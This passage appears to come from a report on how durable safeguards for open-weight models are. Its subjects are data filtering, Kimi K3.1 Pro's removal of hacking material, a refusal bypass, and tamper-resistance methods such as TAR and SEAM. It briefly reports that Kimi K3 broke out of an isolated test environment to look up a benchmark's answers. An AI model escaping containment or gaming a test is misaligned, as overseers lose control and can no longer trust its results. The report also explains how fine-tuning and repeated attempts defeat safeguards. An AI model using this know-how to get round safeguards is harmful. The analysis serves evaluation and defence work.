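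The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on proxy texts. Earlier safeguards for open-weight models had failed within several hundred fine-tuning steps (updates of the weights), often far fewer. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the post-training safeguards the team tested for comparison.

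When the team fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats, the filtered models gained no proxy knowledge, but the safeguards added after training quickly stopped working. A company adapting a filtered model for a harmless purpose can't accidentally teach it facts that aren't in the company's data.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a 10,000-step run takes about 10 hours on a high-end processor and costs only around $50. They treat the 10,000 steps as the effort needed to restore the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues say the models resisted an attack of that length. On either reading, the experiment gives no grounds for relying on the filter beyond 10,000 steps.

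The larger obstacle is finding the right material. In simple terms,

cost of restoring knowledge = computing + data + skill.

The $50 covers only the computing. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on an existing collection of 24,453 documents. Its creators reported spending more than $200,000 on the wider project that produced it, including the tests. A collection of hazardous texts might be harder to assemble, because its makers would need to recognise which texts were correct and useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that gathering good data could cost tens of thousands of dollars, though they acknowledge that nobody has measured how the effort spent on a dataset affects the harm that fine-tuning on it can do. They published their models but withheld the documents they had filtered out.

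Filtering therefore raises the budget b at which R(M, b) includes dangerous models from almost nothing to an amount that depends mostly on data. The increase lasts only while the data stays scarce. If one group assembles a good collection and publishes it, the next person can produce a dangerous model for about $50.

### Information placed in front of the model

A filtered model lacks certain facts but can still use them when they are supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. An attacker who already has the right document, or who connects the model to a search tool, can therefore get round this part of the protection without changing the weights.

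Deep Ignorance argues that someone who can find the document can also read it, so the model may add little. This is fairly convincing for a single fact in a single abstract, but weaker for a more capable model that can find a hundred papers, reconcile them and explain the result to a novice. The paper could not examine that case because it tested models with only 6.9 billion weights.

Circuit-Breaking, one of the safeguards added after training, covered some of this gap. It trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. On the original biology tests, before any tampering, it performed about as well as filtering, doing better when the answer options were shown and worse when they were hidden. It also made models worse at using the abstracts, which filtering could not do. Models with both protections were more resistant than models with only one, both to prompts containing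 worked examples and to direct interference with their internal activity. But when the team fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstracts, every combination of defences failed.

The team also tried training models on false biology, expecting the invented facts to interfere with real ones. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised scores on the tests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false texts made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the questions.

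### Other ways to keep knowledge out

Later studies have tried to make data filtering more precise or more durable. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the equivalent fraction was only about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, and token filtering withstood about ten times as much hostile fine-tuning as a leading method for erasing knowledge after training.

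Rathi and Radford also found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did, which eased a worry that a model ignorant of a subject could not learn to refuse questions about it. A developer could therefore filter the training data and also train the model to refuse.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests a method that confines unwanted knowledge to particular weights during training, so that the developer can delete them before release. Restoring that knowledge took as many fine-tuning steps as it did after strict filtering, but the method also weakened general knowledge somewhat. *DETER* (2026) actively suppresses the unwanted subject during pretraining. Restoring medical knowledge then took substantially more fine-tuning than after filtering alone, and the advantage over token filtering widened sharply at 521 million weights. These experiments,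 which all concern knowledge, suggest that pretraining can do more than it did in Deep Ignorance, but most of the models were smaller than the 6.9-billion-weight models used there. A method that slows relearning also helps less if the attacker has plenty of data and cheap computing.

### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2 is an open-weight model of DNA from the Arc Institute and its collaborators. It learned from DNA sequences much as a language model learns from text. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), published in *Nature*, the training data contained 9 trillion DNA base pairs. Scientists can use the model to predict the effects of genetic changes and to design new sequences.

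Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants) from its training data. They wanted to avoid spreading the ability to manipulate or design viruses that cause human disease. They kept bacteriophages, which infect bacteria, and BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that researchers have since used the model to design bacteriophages that can kill their hosts. The model kept this useful and closely related ability despite the exclusion.

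Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested whether fine-tuning could undo the exclusion. One of their measures was perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next letter of DNA. Lower is better, and guessing at random among the four letters gives 4. On human-infecting viruses absent from its training data, the released model had a median perplexity of 3.83, barely better than guessing. Fine-tuning it on 110 genomes of other harmful viruses lowered this to 3.55. A control version fine-tuned on bacteriophages reached 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tuned versions was not statistically significant. Perplexity on the 110 genomes used for fine-tuning fell to 2.16, but that may partly reflect memorisation.

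In their second test, models predicted which mutations would help an unfamiliar virus escape antibodies. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the released Evo 2 was at chance, the fine-tuned version scored 0.59, and an existing specialist tool scored 0.8. The fine-tuned model therefore posed no marginal risk on this task. Black and colleagues warn that one general model might help with many tasks they did not test. They also warn that their results may understate what fine-tuning can restore, because limited computing power meant they had to use a cut-down version of the model.

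Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that the results of fine-tuning Evo 2 depended heavily on how closely related the viruses were. After less than one processor-hour of fine-tuning on close relatives, Evo 2 predicted the DNA of an excluded species as well as it predicted harmless DNA. Fine-tuning restored this ability poorly across broader biological groups, where long fine-tuning reduced perplexity by about 20% in one case and made no significant difference in another.

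They also compared the model's predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. The correlation, which would be 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after about 29 processor-hours. That brought Evo 2 close to a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. A simple statistical reading of the unaltered model's internal activity reached 0.159, so some of the relevant signal was already present, although the model's ordinary output did not show it. CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a Princeton post about the study, describes such knowledge as "never truly gone in the first place". But a correlation of 0.16 is weak, and Wei and colleagues do not think their results show that Evo 2 poses a real-world threat.

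### A comparison with unfiltered twins

Neither study had an unfiltered version of Evo 2, so neither could measure how much capability the exclusion had removed or what share of it was recovered. Maiwald and colleagues addressed this by training pairs of protein models that were identical except that one model in each pair was trained without viral proteins or their close relatives. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion weights.

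Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. In predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, models trained with a slightly narrower filter gained only 36% as much from greater size as unfiltered models did. For other proteins, they gained 99% as much. Filtering therefore limited mainly the ability it was meant to limit.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of it. Even fine-tuning on permitted, non-viral measurements recovered part of the ability to predict viral mutations, whereas the harmless fine-tuning in Deep Ignorance had restored nothing. Larger models cost more to restore, and the largest took between $47 and $79 in computing. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models. At the sizes they tested, it would stop hardly anyone who had the data and knew how to use it.

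The study trained each model only once, and its tests measure skill with viral proteins, which falls short of an ability to cause harm. Still, its comparison with otherwise identical unfiltered models makes it the clearest evidence that a filter can work well at release and be easy to reverse afterwards.

### Why the biology models gave way more easily

Filtering looks durable in Deep Ignorance and fragile in the biological models partly because the attacks are compared by number of fine-tuning steps. Each step in the protein study covered about eight times as many tokens as one in Deep Ignorance. The protein models needed up to 1.4 billion tokens to recover, while the longest Deep Ignorance attack used about 300 million. Computing costs were similar, at under $80 and around $50, so the language models look much harder to attack when effort is measured in steps than in dollars.

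The size of the added dataset helps explain the Evo 2 results. Black and colleagues added only 110 genomes, and the ability only partly returned. Wei and colleagues used larger collections for some tests, but the results depended more on how closely the added viruses resembled the missing one than on the length of fine-tuning.

The skills also differ in breadth. WMDP-Bio covers six subject areas, and many of its questions depend on separate facts. The Evo 2 tests measured narrow skills in finding patterns, and related viruses share much of their DNA, so a model that learns from one also learns about others. Casper and colleagues, reviewing the evidence up to early 2026, conclude that filtering lasts better when it covers a whole field of science rather than a niche topic. They add that implementation details matter. OpenAI, for example, found that cutting some of gpt-oss's biology data made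 no substantial difference.

How easily an attacker can get the missing data probably matters most. Scientists share genetic sequences openly, in standard formats that a model can learn from directly. Hazardous written knowledge is scattered through many kinds of document, and a person has to judge what is relevant and correct. An attacker restoring a genome model can therefore skip much of the collecting and checking that a language model would require.

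Skill is becoming less of a barrier in either case. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says excluding data slows or deters adversaries but does not block them. It also argues that AI coding assistants are reducing the expertise needed to fine-tune a biological model.

When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of virus from the training data, the models became worse mainly at those families and did not compensate by learning from others. They conclude that restricting access to data on a few dangerous families could make a filter last longer while leaving other research mostly unaffected. Database operators and governments would have to impose that restriction, because a model developer cannot arrange it through a review of its own model.

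### Safety pretraining and refusals

Some researchers use pretraining to influence how a model behaves as well as what it learns. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered harmful web text, rewrote some of it in safer contexts, added examples of refusals and moral education, and tagged unsafe passages so that the model could learn to avoid them. The rewritten text came to 100 billion tokens. Attempts to get harmful answers out of the resulting models succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%, with no loss on standard tests. This result shows how often the models complied with harmful requests, not whether they lacked the knowledge to answer them.

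O'Brien and colleagues tested two of the models from that project, one unfiltered and one trained without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning and much easier to mislead with a prompt full of examples of harmful compliance. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for propensities such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. A model can pick up a manner of responding from a few examples, and it may need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise and reject it. The hypothesis fits both sets of results, though the models in this comparison had only 1.7 billion weights.

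The full set of measures seems to hold up better than filtering alone. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) took models from different stages of the same project and applied a light edit that suppresses refusals. Models that had only refusal training were the most fragile, while the model that combined filtering, rewriting, tags and refusals still refused most harmful requests. The study used only 50 harmful prompts and one kind of edit, so a determined attacker might do better. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) likewise reports that models with safety built into pretraining keep it substantially better under later fine-tuning than models that receive it only after pretraining, though they may be somewhat less useful in general.

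A developer that wants both kinds of protection has to test them separately, because a model that rarely gives harmful answers may still have the knowledge, and one with a low biology score may still help when someone supplies the facts. Filtering is even harder in computer security, where attacking a system takes much of the same knowledge as writing and defending software. Casper and colleagues list whether filtering can separate the two as an open question, and Moonshot ran into that problem when it removed cyber data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

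## Kimi K3.1 Pro, weakened at hacking before release

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, opened Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, to users on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Testers from two governments examined its hacking ability before anyone could download it. In October Moonshot launched a much stronger successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and reported that it had removed hacking material from the training data to limit what the open release could do. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, so it also shows how much continued training can change a tested model.

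### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, its American counterpart, published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the deadline for the weights. It covers two tests. The first, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit, meaning code that turns a flaw into an attack. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The second test uses a 32-step simulated company network on which AISI had also tried GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench percentages.

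| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models managed six or seven. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it initial access. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because it had a route deliberately built in for the attacker, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

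K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or attacking the network, so refusals can't explain its low scores, and removing them would probably have raised the scores only slightly. The institutes tested the US models with their outer safeguards off, although the public versions have them on. The 44-point difference on ExploitBench is therefore a difference in ability. The practical difference may be smaller for an attacker choosing a tool, because a stronger closed model may block the request.

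The assessment came four days before the planned release of the weights, so Moonshot could still have postponed publication but had little time for anything else, such as retraining the model. Moonshot published the weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports. The results still gave defenders an early estimate of what attackers would soon be able to download, and later reviewers a baseline.

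The institutes did not have the weights, and they could run only some tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3. Their overall estimate of its hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone, so it is uncertain. They measured M, the model as its developer supplied it, and could not examine what further training might add. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) describes how K3 broke out of an isolated test environment in August, after the planned release date, to find a benchmark's answers online.

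K3's weakness at hacking may come from its training data. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder suggests that such outputs would contain little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block those requests. K3 could then have become good at programming without becoming equally good at hacking. If this conjecture is right, the low score in July reflected a gap in K3's training data that more training could fill.

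### What Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro's training

Moonshot AI launched K3.1 Pro through its apps and API on 23 October and put the weights on Hugging Face on 4 November. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of K3 post-trained with substantially more computing power. Much of the post-training was reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

The model steadily became better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's explanation that the general data used for mid-training, a phase between pretraining and reinforcement learning, included security material, as did some of the reinforcement-learning tasks. For the open release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability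 in new Kimi model* adds that the removed tasks included vulnerability research.

These changes came later in training than the ones in Deep Ignorance, where the filtered models were never trained on the target material. K3.1 Pro starts from K3, which had finished pretraining and could already carry out a simulated network attack. Removing data from the later stages could slow the growth of an existing ability but could not remove the model's knowledge of the subject.

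Moonshot measured the effect on an internal test called xdev-bench-hard. The model receives a program's source code, a working copy of the program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It has three attempts to get the program to run arbitrary code with standard protections switched on. The targets include the Linux kernel. The released version solved 81.0% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the removals and 33.3% for the earlier K3.

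The additional training raised the score by 47.7 points with the removals and would have raised it by 57.2 without them, so the removals prevented about a sixth of the gain. This suggests that most of the improvement came from general training in programming and long tasks, though Moonshot may also have missed some of the security material. Either explanation fits Casper and colleagues' doubt about filtering in computer security.

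The increase from K3 also gives a measure of what the July assessment could not cover. Moonshot started from the model the institutes had tested and, within about three months of their report, had a version that solved more than twice as many tasks. Few others could match Moonshot's data and computing power, but anyone who can may start from K3's published weights. For a sufficiently large b, R(K3, b) therefore includes a model about as good at exploits as K3.1 Pro, and probably one as good as the version Moonshot kept back.

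### How much a drop of 9.5 points means

The 9.5-point difference may come from a very small test. Moonshot's five published scores on it are 33.3%, 57.1%, 81.0%, 85.7% and 90.5%, which match 7, 12, 17, 18 and 19 tasks out of 21. A test with a multiple of 21 tasks could give the same percentages. If there are only 21, the two versions of K3.1 Pro differ by two tasks, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about two times in three if the versions were equally able (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.66). With 210 tasks, the same percentages would be good evidence of a real difference.

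Suppose the difference is real. The failure rate doubles, from 9.5% to 19.0%, which could matter to an attacker who needs one particular flaw in one particular system. It matters much less to someone who can choose among targets. If an attacker tries two flaws and the results are independent, the chance that at least one exploit works is

released version: 1 − 0.19² ≈ 96%

version without the removals: 1 − 0.095² ≈ 99%.

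The difference almost disappears when there are a few more flaws to choose from. Maier values the comparison because developers rarely publish results with and without a safety measure, but also says the reduction is smaller than its presentation suggests. The model can still exploit four in five of these flaws, which makes it a capable tool for attackers.

The removal also hinders defenders, who use the same skill to check their own software. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations do this, including for older systems that rarely get a security review. Removing more of the skill would further limit attacks but weaken that argument. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so the released model is still strong at coding. Comparing its score with that of the version without the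 removals would show whether they reduced its coding ability.

### The aim of staying behind the frontier

The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* quotes Moonshot's aim as not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a narrower goal than making K3.1 Pro harmless. According to Maier, Moonshot says the model meets this aim because it remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

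Moonshot's own benchmark table allows a partial check. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reprinted it when the weights came out. The table includes ExploitBench and ExploitGym, another test of exploit development. The figures for K3 and for the version without the removals come from the sources already named.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | xdev-bench-hard |
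|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | open | 32.2 | – | 33.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | open | 54.4 | 15.0 | 57.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | open | – | – | 85.7 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | open | 74.7 | 20.7 | 81.0 |
| K3.1 Pro, without the removals | unpublished | – | – | 90.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | closed | 83.0 | 30.4 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 91.0 | 34.5 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 100 | 42.4 | – |

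K3.1 Pro scores below all three closed models on both tests they share, which supports Moonshot's claim. But GPT-6 Astra already has a perfect score on ExploitBench, so no open model could extend the frontier on that test, whatever its training data included. Moonshot would probably have met its stated aim without removing anything from the data.

Other open models are a stricter standard for judging a release, because attackers can already use their weights without a company watching. By this standard, the result depends on the benchmark. On xdev-bench-hard, the removals moved K3.1 Pro from about 5 points above DeepSeek's model to about 5 points below it. If the test has 21 tasks, that is a change from one task above to one below. On ExploitBench, the released K3.1 Pro scored 20 points more than GLM-5.3, the only other current open model with a result in the table. K3.1 Pro may therefore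 have noticeably increased the hacking capability that attackers can download, even though it remained behind the best closed models. A DeepSeek score on ExploitBench would help settle this.

Moonshot also had political reasons to show restraint. In the week before the launch, China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, according to The Indian Express. The draft was still open for comment. U.S. officials treat Chinese open models themselves as a security question, and the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips.

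### How many months open models trail closed ones

A promise to stay behind closed models limits an open release only as much as the distance between them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures that distance in time. AISI looks for a closed model with about the same score as a new open one and counts the months between their releases:

lag = release date of the open model − release date of the closed model it matches.

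On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older. AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months. The lower end comes from these tasks and the upper end from the simulated company network, which AISI considers weaker evidence because there are far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

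AISI did not tune its set-up to get the best results from the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also warns that it cannot predict from the estimate whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi judged K3 to be at least four months behind in general ability, with a median guess of six.

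K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% on ExploitBench, close to the 76.2% that leading US models averaged in July, so in late October it roughly matched closed models that were at least three months old. The comparison is rough because Moonshot and the institutes ran the test separately, and differences in set-up could easily shift the result by a few points.

AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models to repair systems before similar ability becomes available without the same safeguards. Lower prices may then add to the pressure on defenders. At the developers' list prices, one full attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far. Moonshot's aim allows open releases to become more capable as closed models advance, so it delays an ability by some months but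 does not rule it out.

### How FAR.AI got past the refusals

K3.1 Pro also has refusal training. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine tested it for FAR.AI in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), published on 9 November, five days after the weights came out. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. After a simple manipulation that involved no retraining, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. The manipulation worked in every field they tested.

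The low figure for direct requests does not establish an improvement on K3, which attempted every kind of offensive work the institutes set it, because the two tests differ too much. FAR.AI made harmful requests, while the institutes gave K3 technical tasks in a test environment. A model can refuse harmful requests and still attempt technical tasks of this kind.

FAR.AI's result shows that the refusals offer very little protection against someone who knows the method. It does not show whether the removals from the training data worked. In Dombrowski and colleagues' terms, the manipulation raises compliance, while Moonshot intended its removals to lower accuracy in one field, so a model that has stopped refusing can still write an exploit that fails.

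The consequences may be more serious in chemistry and biology, because Moonshot described removing only cyber material. The refusals were supposed to keep misusers from getting whatever information K3.1 Pro contains on those subjects. The compliance rate does not measure how accurate or useful the answers were.

### Whether fine-tuning could restore the lost ability

Restoring the missing 9.5 points would require security data and suitable training tasks. Much of the raw material is public because researchers routinely publish details of flaws once a fix is available, and defenders need those details to stay public. The model already scores 81.0%, so an attacker would be strengthening a skill it mostly has. The licence does not prevent ordinary fine-tuning. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that it permits modification and redistribution, and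 that its two main conditions concern large companies' revenue and branding.

Restoring the model's hacking ability could still be somewhat difficult. OpenAI's hacking exercises barely improved gpt-oss, so a modest collection of exercises may not be enough. Building reinforcement learning tasks takes skill, since each needs a vulnerable program and a reliable way to check whether the attack worked. K3.1 Pro's weights also take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 when heavily compressed, which is too much for ordinary computers. A criminal group might have to rent a large cluster.

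A direct test would fine-tune both versions of K3.1 Pro on the same security data, with the same budget b, and compare them:

remaining gap at b = score of the version without the removals − score of the released version.

The gap is 9.5 points before any fine-tuning. If a few hundred dollars of training on public data closed it, the removals would constrain only people who use the model unmodified. They would be a substantial safeguard if the gap remained after training on a budget of millions of dollars, like the one OpenAI assumed. A further run on harmless programming data would test whether ordinary customisation closes the gap by accident.

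The test would need more tasks than xdev-bench-hard appears to have. A tester would need roughly 200 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90.5% to 81.0%. The tasks should use flaws that became public after the training data ended, so that the model cannot have memorised the answers, and should be hard enough to leave room for improvement. ExploitGym, on which the released model scored 20.7%, would leave more room than a test on which both versions score near the top. Outsiders can already fine-tune the released weights and see how far the score rises, but only Moonshot has the other version for comparison.

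## Training safeguards to resist fine-tuning

Moonshot tried to limit K3.1 Pro by changing its training data. A developer can also train a finished model so that later fine-tuning fails or damages the model. This would be cheaper than repeating pretraining without hazardous data, and it would still make the dangerous models in R(M, b) harder to reach. Researchers have proposed dozens of such methods. One of the most prominent is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which a team from the Center for AI Safety, Lapis Labs and several universities first published in August 2024.

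### How TAR trains against simulated attacks

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) mainly wanted to stop a model from regaining knowledge about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 to turn its internal processing of such text into random noise. This lowered its accuracy on hazardous biology questions to about 27%, close to guessing, but hostile fine-tuning then raised it to about 62%.

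They then added a second stage to make the suppression last. It repeats the following loop 750 times:

1. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
2. At several points along the way, test the copy on hazardous text that the simulated attacker did not use.
3. Calculate what change to the weights would make the altered copy worse at that text, and apply the change to the original model.
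4. In the same update, train the original model on ordinary text so that it keeps its useful abilities. Then discard the copy.

In symbols, let θ stand for the model's weights. The training looks for the θ with the lowest value of

L(θ) = λ₁ × (average of H(a(θ)) over all a in T) + λ₂ × K(θ).

Here a is one simulated attack, a(θ) is the weights it produces, and T is the collection of attacks used in training. H measures how confidently the altered model predicts hazardous text, and K measures how much ordinary performance the original model has lost. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative importance of the two goals.

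H is the sum of p log p over all possible next tokens, where p is the probability that the altered model gives to each token. H is lowest when every token is equally likely and the model is purely guessing. Tamirisa and colleagues also tried maximising the attacker's prediction error, but the error rose sharply for the first few steps of the simulated attack and soon fell again. Maximising uncertainty held the attack back for its full length.

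K combines the prediction error on ordinary text with the squared distance between the model's internal activity on that text and its activity before the second stage. Resisting attacks conflicts with preserving ordinary performance. When the team raised λ₁ from 1 to 4 in the biology version, average accuracy on hazardous questions after attacks fell from 39.9% to 35.2%, but accuracy on ordinary questions also fell, from 62.5% to 54.7%.

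### How SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning backfire

TAR is meant to stop an attacker's training from making progress. SEAM, the method in *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025), instead lets harmful fine-tuning proceed but tries to make it ruin the rest of the model, so that the result is useless to the attacker.

SEAM relies on gradients. The gradient for a set of examples is the direction in which a change to the weights would raise the model's prediction error fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Let g₁ be the gradient for harmful examples, g₂ the gradient for ordinary ones, and E the prediction error on ordinary text. If an attacker takes a small training step of size η on harmful examples, the ordinary error changes by roughly

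E(θ − ηg₁) − E(θ) ≈ −η (g₁ · g₂).

When the two gradients point in similar directions, the product g₁ · g₂ is positive and the attacker's step improves ordinary performance as well. When they point in opposite directions, the product is negative and every step towards harm makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM therefore trains the model to minimise

L(θ) = U(θ) + αP(θ) + β cos(g₁, g₂).

The last term is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which runs from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). U makes the model worse at producing harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model in the process. P trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also helps keep its ordinary abilities stable. α and β set the balance.

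On a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, SEAM lowered the average score on four ordinary tests from 51.6% to 50.8%. Weak attacks left the model mostly harmless, and the strongest pushed its average score below 30%, which is close to guessing on some of the tests. Wang and colleagues found no attack that produced a model both harmful and capable. They tried a few attacks adapted to the defence, but left open whether a more specialised attacker could preserve the model's abilities and whether SEAM works on very large models.

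TAR and SEAM overlap in practice, because when TAR withstood an attack, the model had usually lost much of its ordinary ability too. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable, since it is up to the attacker to keep the model useful afterward.

### Why small changes reversed the verdict on TAR

Four months after TAR appeared, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested it and an earlier defence, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The TAR paper had claimed resistance to up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps, based on 28 test attacks.

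Qi and colleagues, from Princeton and Google, repeated three of those attacks five times each, changing only the random seed, which determines details such as the order of the training examples. The original paper had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on hazardous biology questions to about 45%. In the retest, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, not far below the undefended model. The original figures were within the range observed in the retest, but they understated what an attacker could achieve.

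An attacker can run the same fine-tuning several times and keep the best copy. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A defence that stops 80% of attempts would fail about 67% of the time against someone who tries five times, and about 89% of the time against someone who tries ten.

Other small changes had similar effects. Attacks became more reliable when the researchers switched to a widely used training program from the one written for the original study, and slightly different training settings consistently broke the defence. The wording around the test questions also affected scores. Before anyone had altered the weights, the first released version of TAR scored about 25% on the biology questions in their usual format, but more than 45% in the model's normal chat format.

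Qi and colleagues also objected to the way the original paper averaged its results. Of the 28 attacks, 20 were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset, and the two that most clearly broke the defence had little weight in the average. Suppose, with invented figures, that 26 attacks leave a model at 28% and two raise it to 65%. The average of 30.6% makes the defence look successful, but anyone who uses one of the two effective attacks gets 65%. A review that aims to bound the worst model in R(M, b) needs the highest result.

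Tamirisa and colleagues investigated and found that a software fault had made their tests present examples in the same orders as in training, and that their "ordinary" text had contained a lot of the biology they were trying to suppress. After correcting both problems, they revised their claims, reporting consistent resistance for 500 steps and variable results at 1,000. The revised paper gives these averages for 26 attacks on the biology version, alongside two earlier methods of suppressing knowledge, where guessing would score 25%.

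| Defence | Ordinary questions, before attack | Hazardous biology, before attack | Hazardous biology, after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

TAR still did far better than the alternatives in the retest, but the results supported a claim of resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps rather than thousands. A version of TAR built to protect refusals did less well even in the developers' own tests. After fine-tuning, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers from it succeeded, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

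### Whether the knowledge had gone

The retest also casts doubt on whether these methods remove knowledge. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the corrected TAR model on biology text covering knowledge its developers had wanted it to keep. That text should have contained none of the suppressed material, yet the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions largely recovered. RepNoise likewise lost much of its effect after fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data.

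If fine-tuning on harmless text can restore an ability, the ability was probably still in the weights. In Deep Ignorance, however, O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on unrelated text restored nothing when the training data had been filtered. A model may therefore score low on a knowledge test either because it lacks the knowledge or because it has learned not to show it, and the score alone does not show which.

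### What TamperBench found

Developers of defences have often reported resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers have confirmed only several hundred. One reason is that each team chose its own attacks, settings and measures. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, built a common test and applied it to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama 3 to which other researchers had added defences, including TAR.

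The test covers nine alterations. Two imitate ordinary customisation with harmless data, six train the model on harmful material, and one interferes with the model's internal activity while it runs. For each combination of model and alteration, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result, so that a defence could not pass just because they had picked poor settings.

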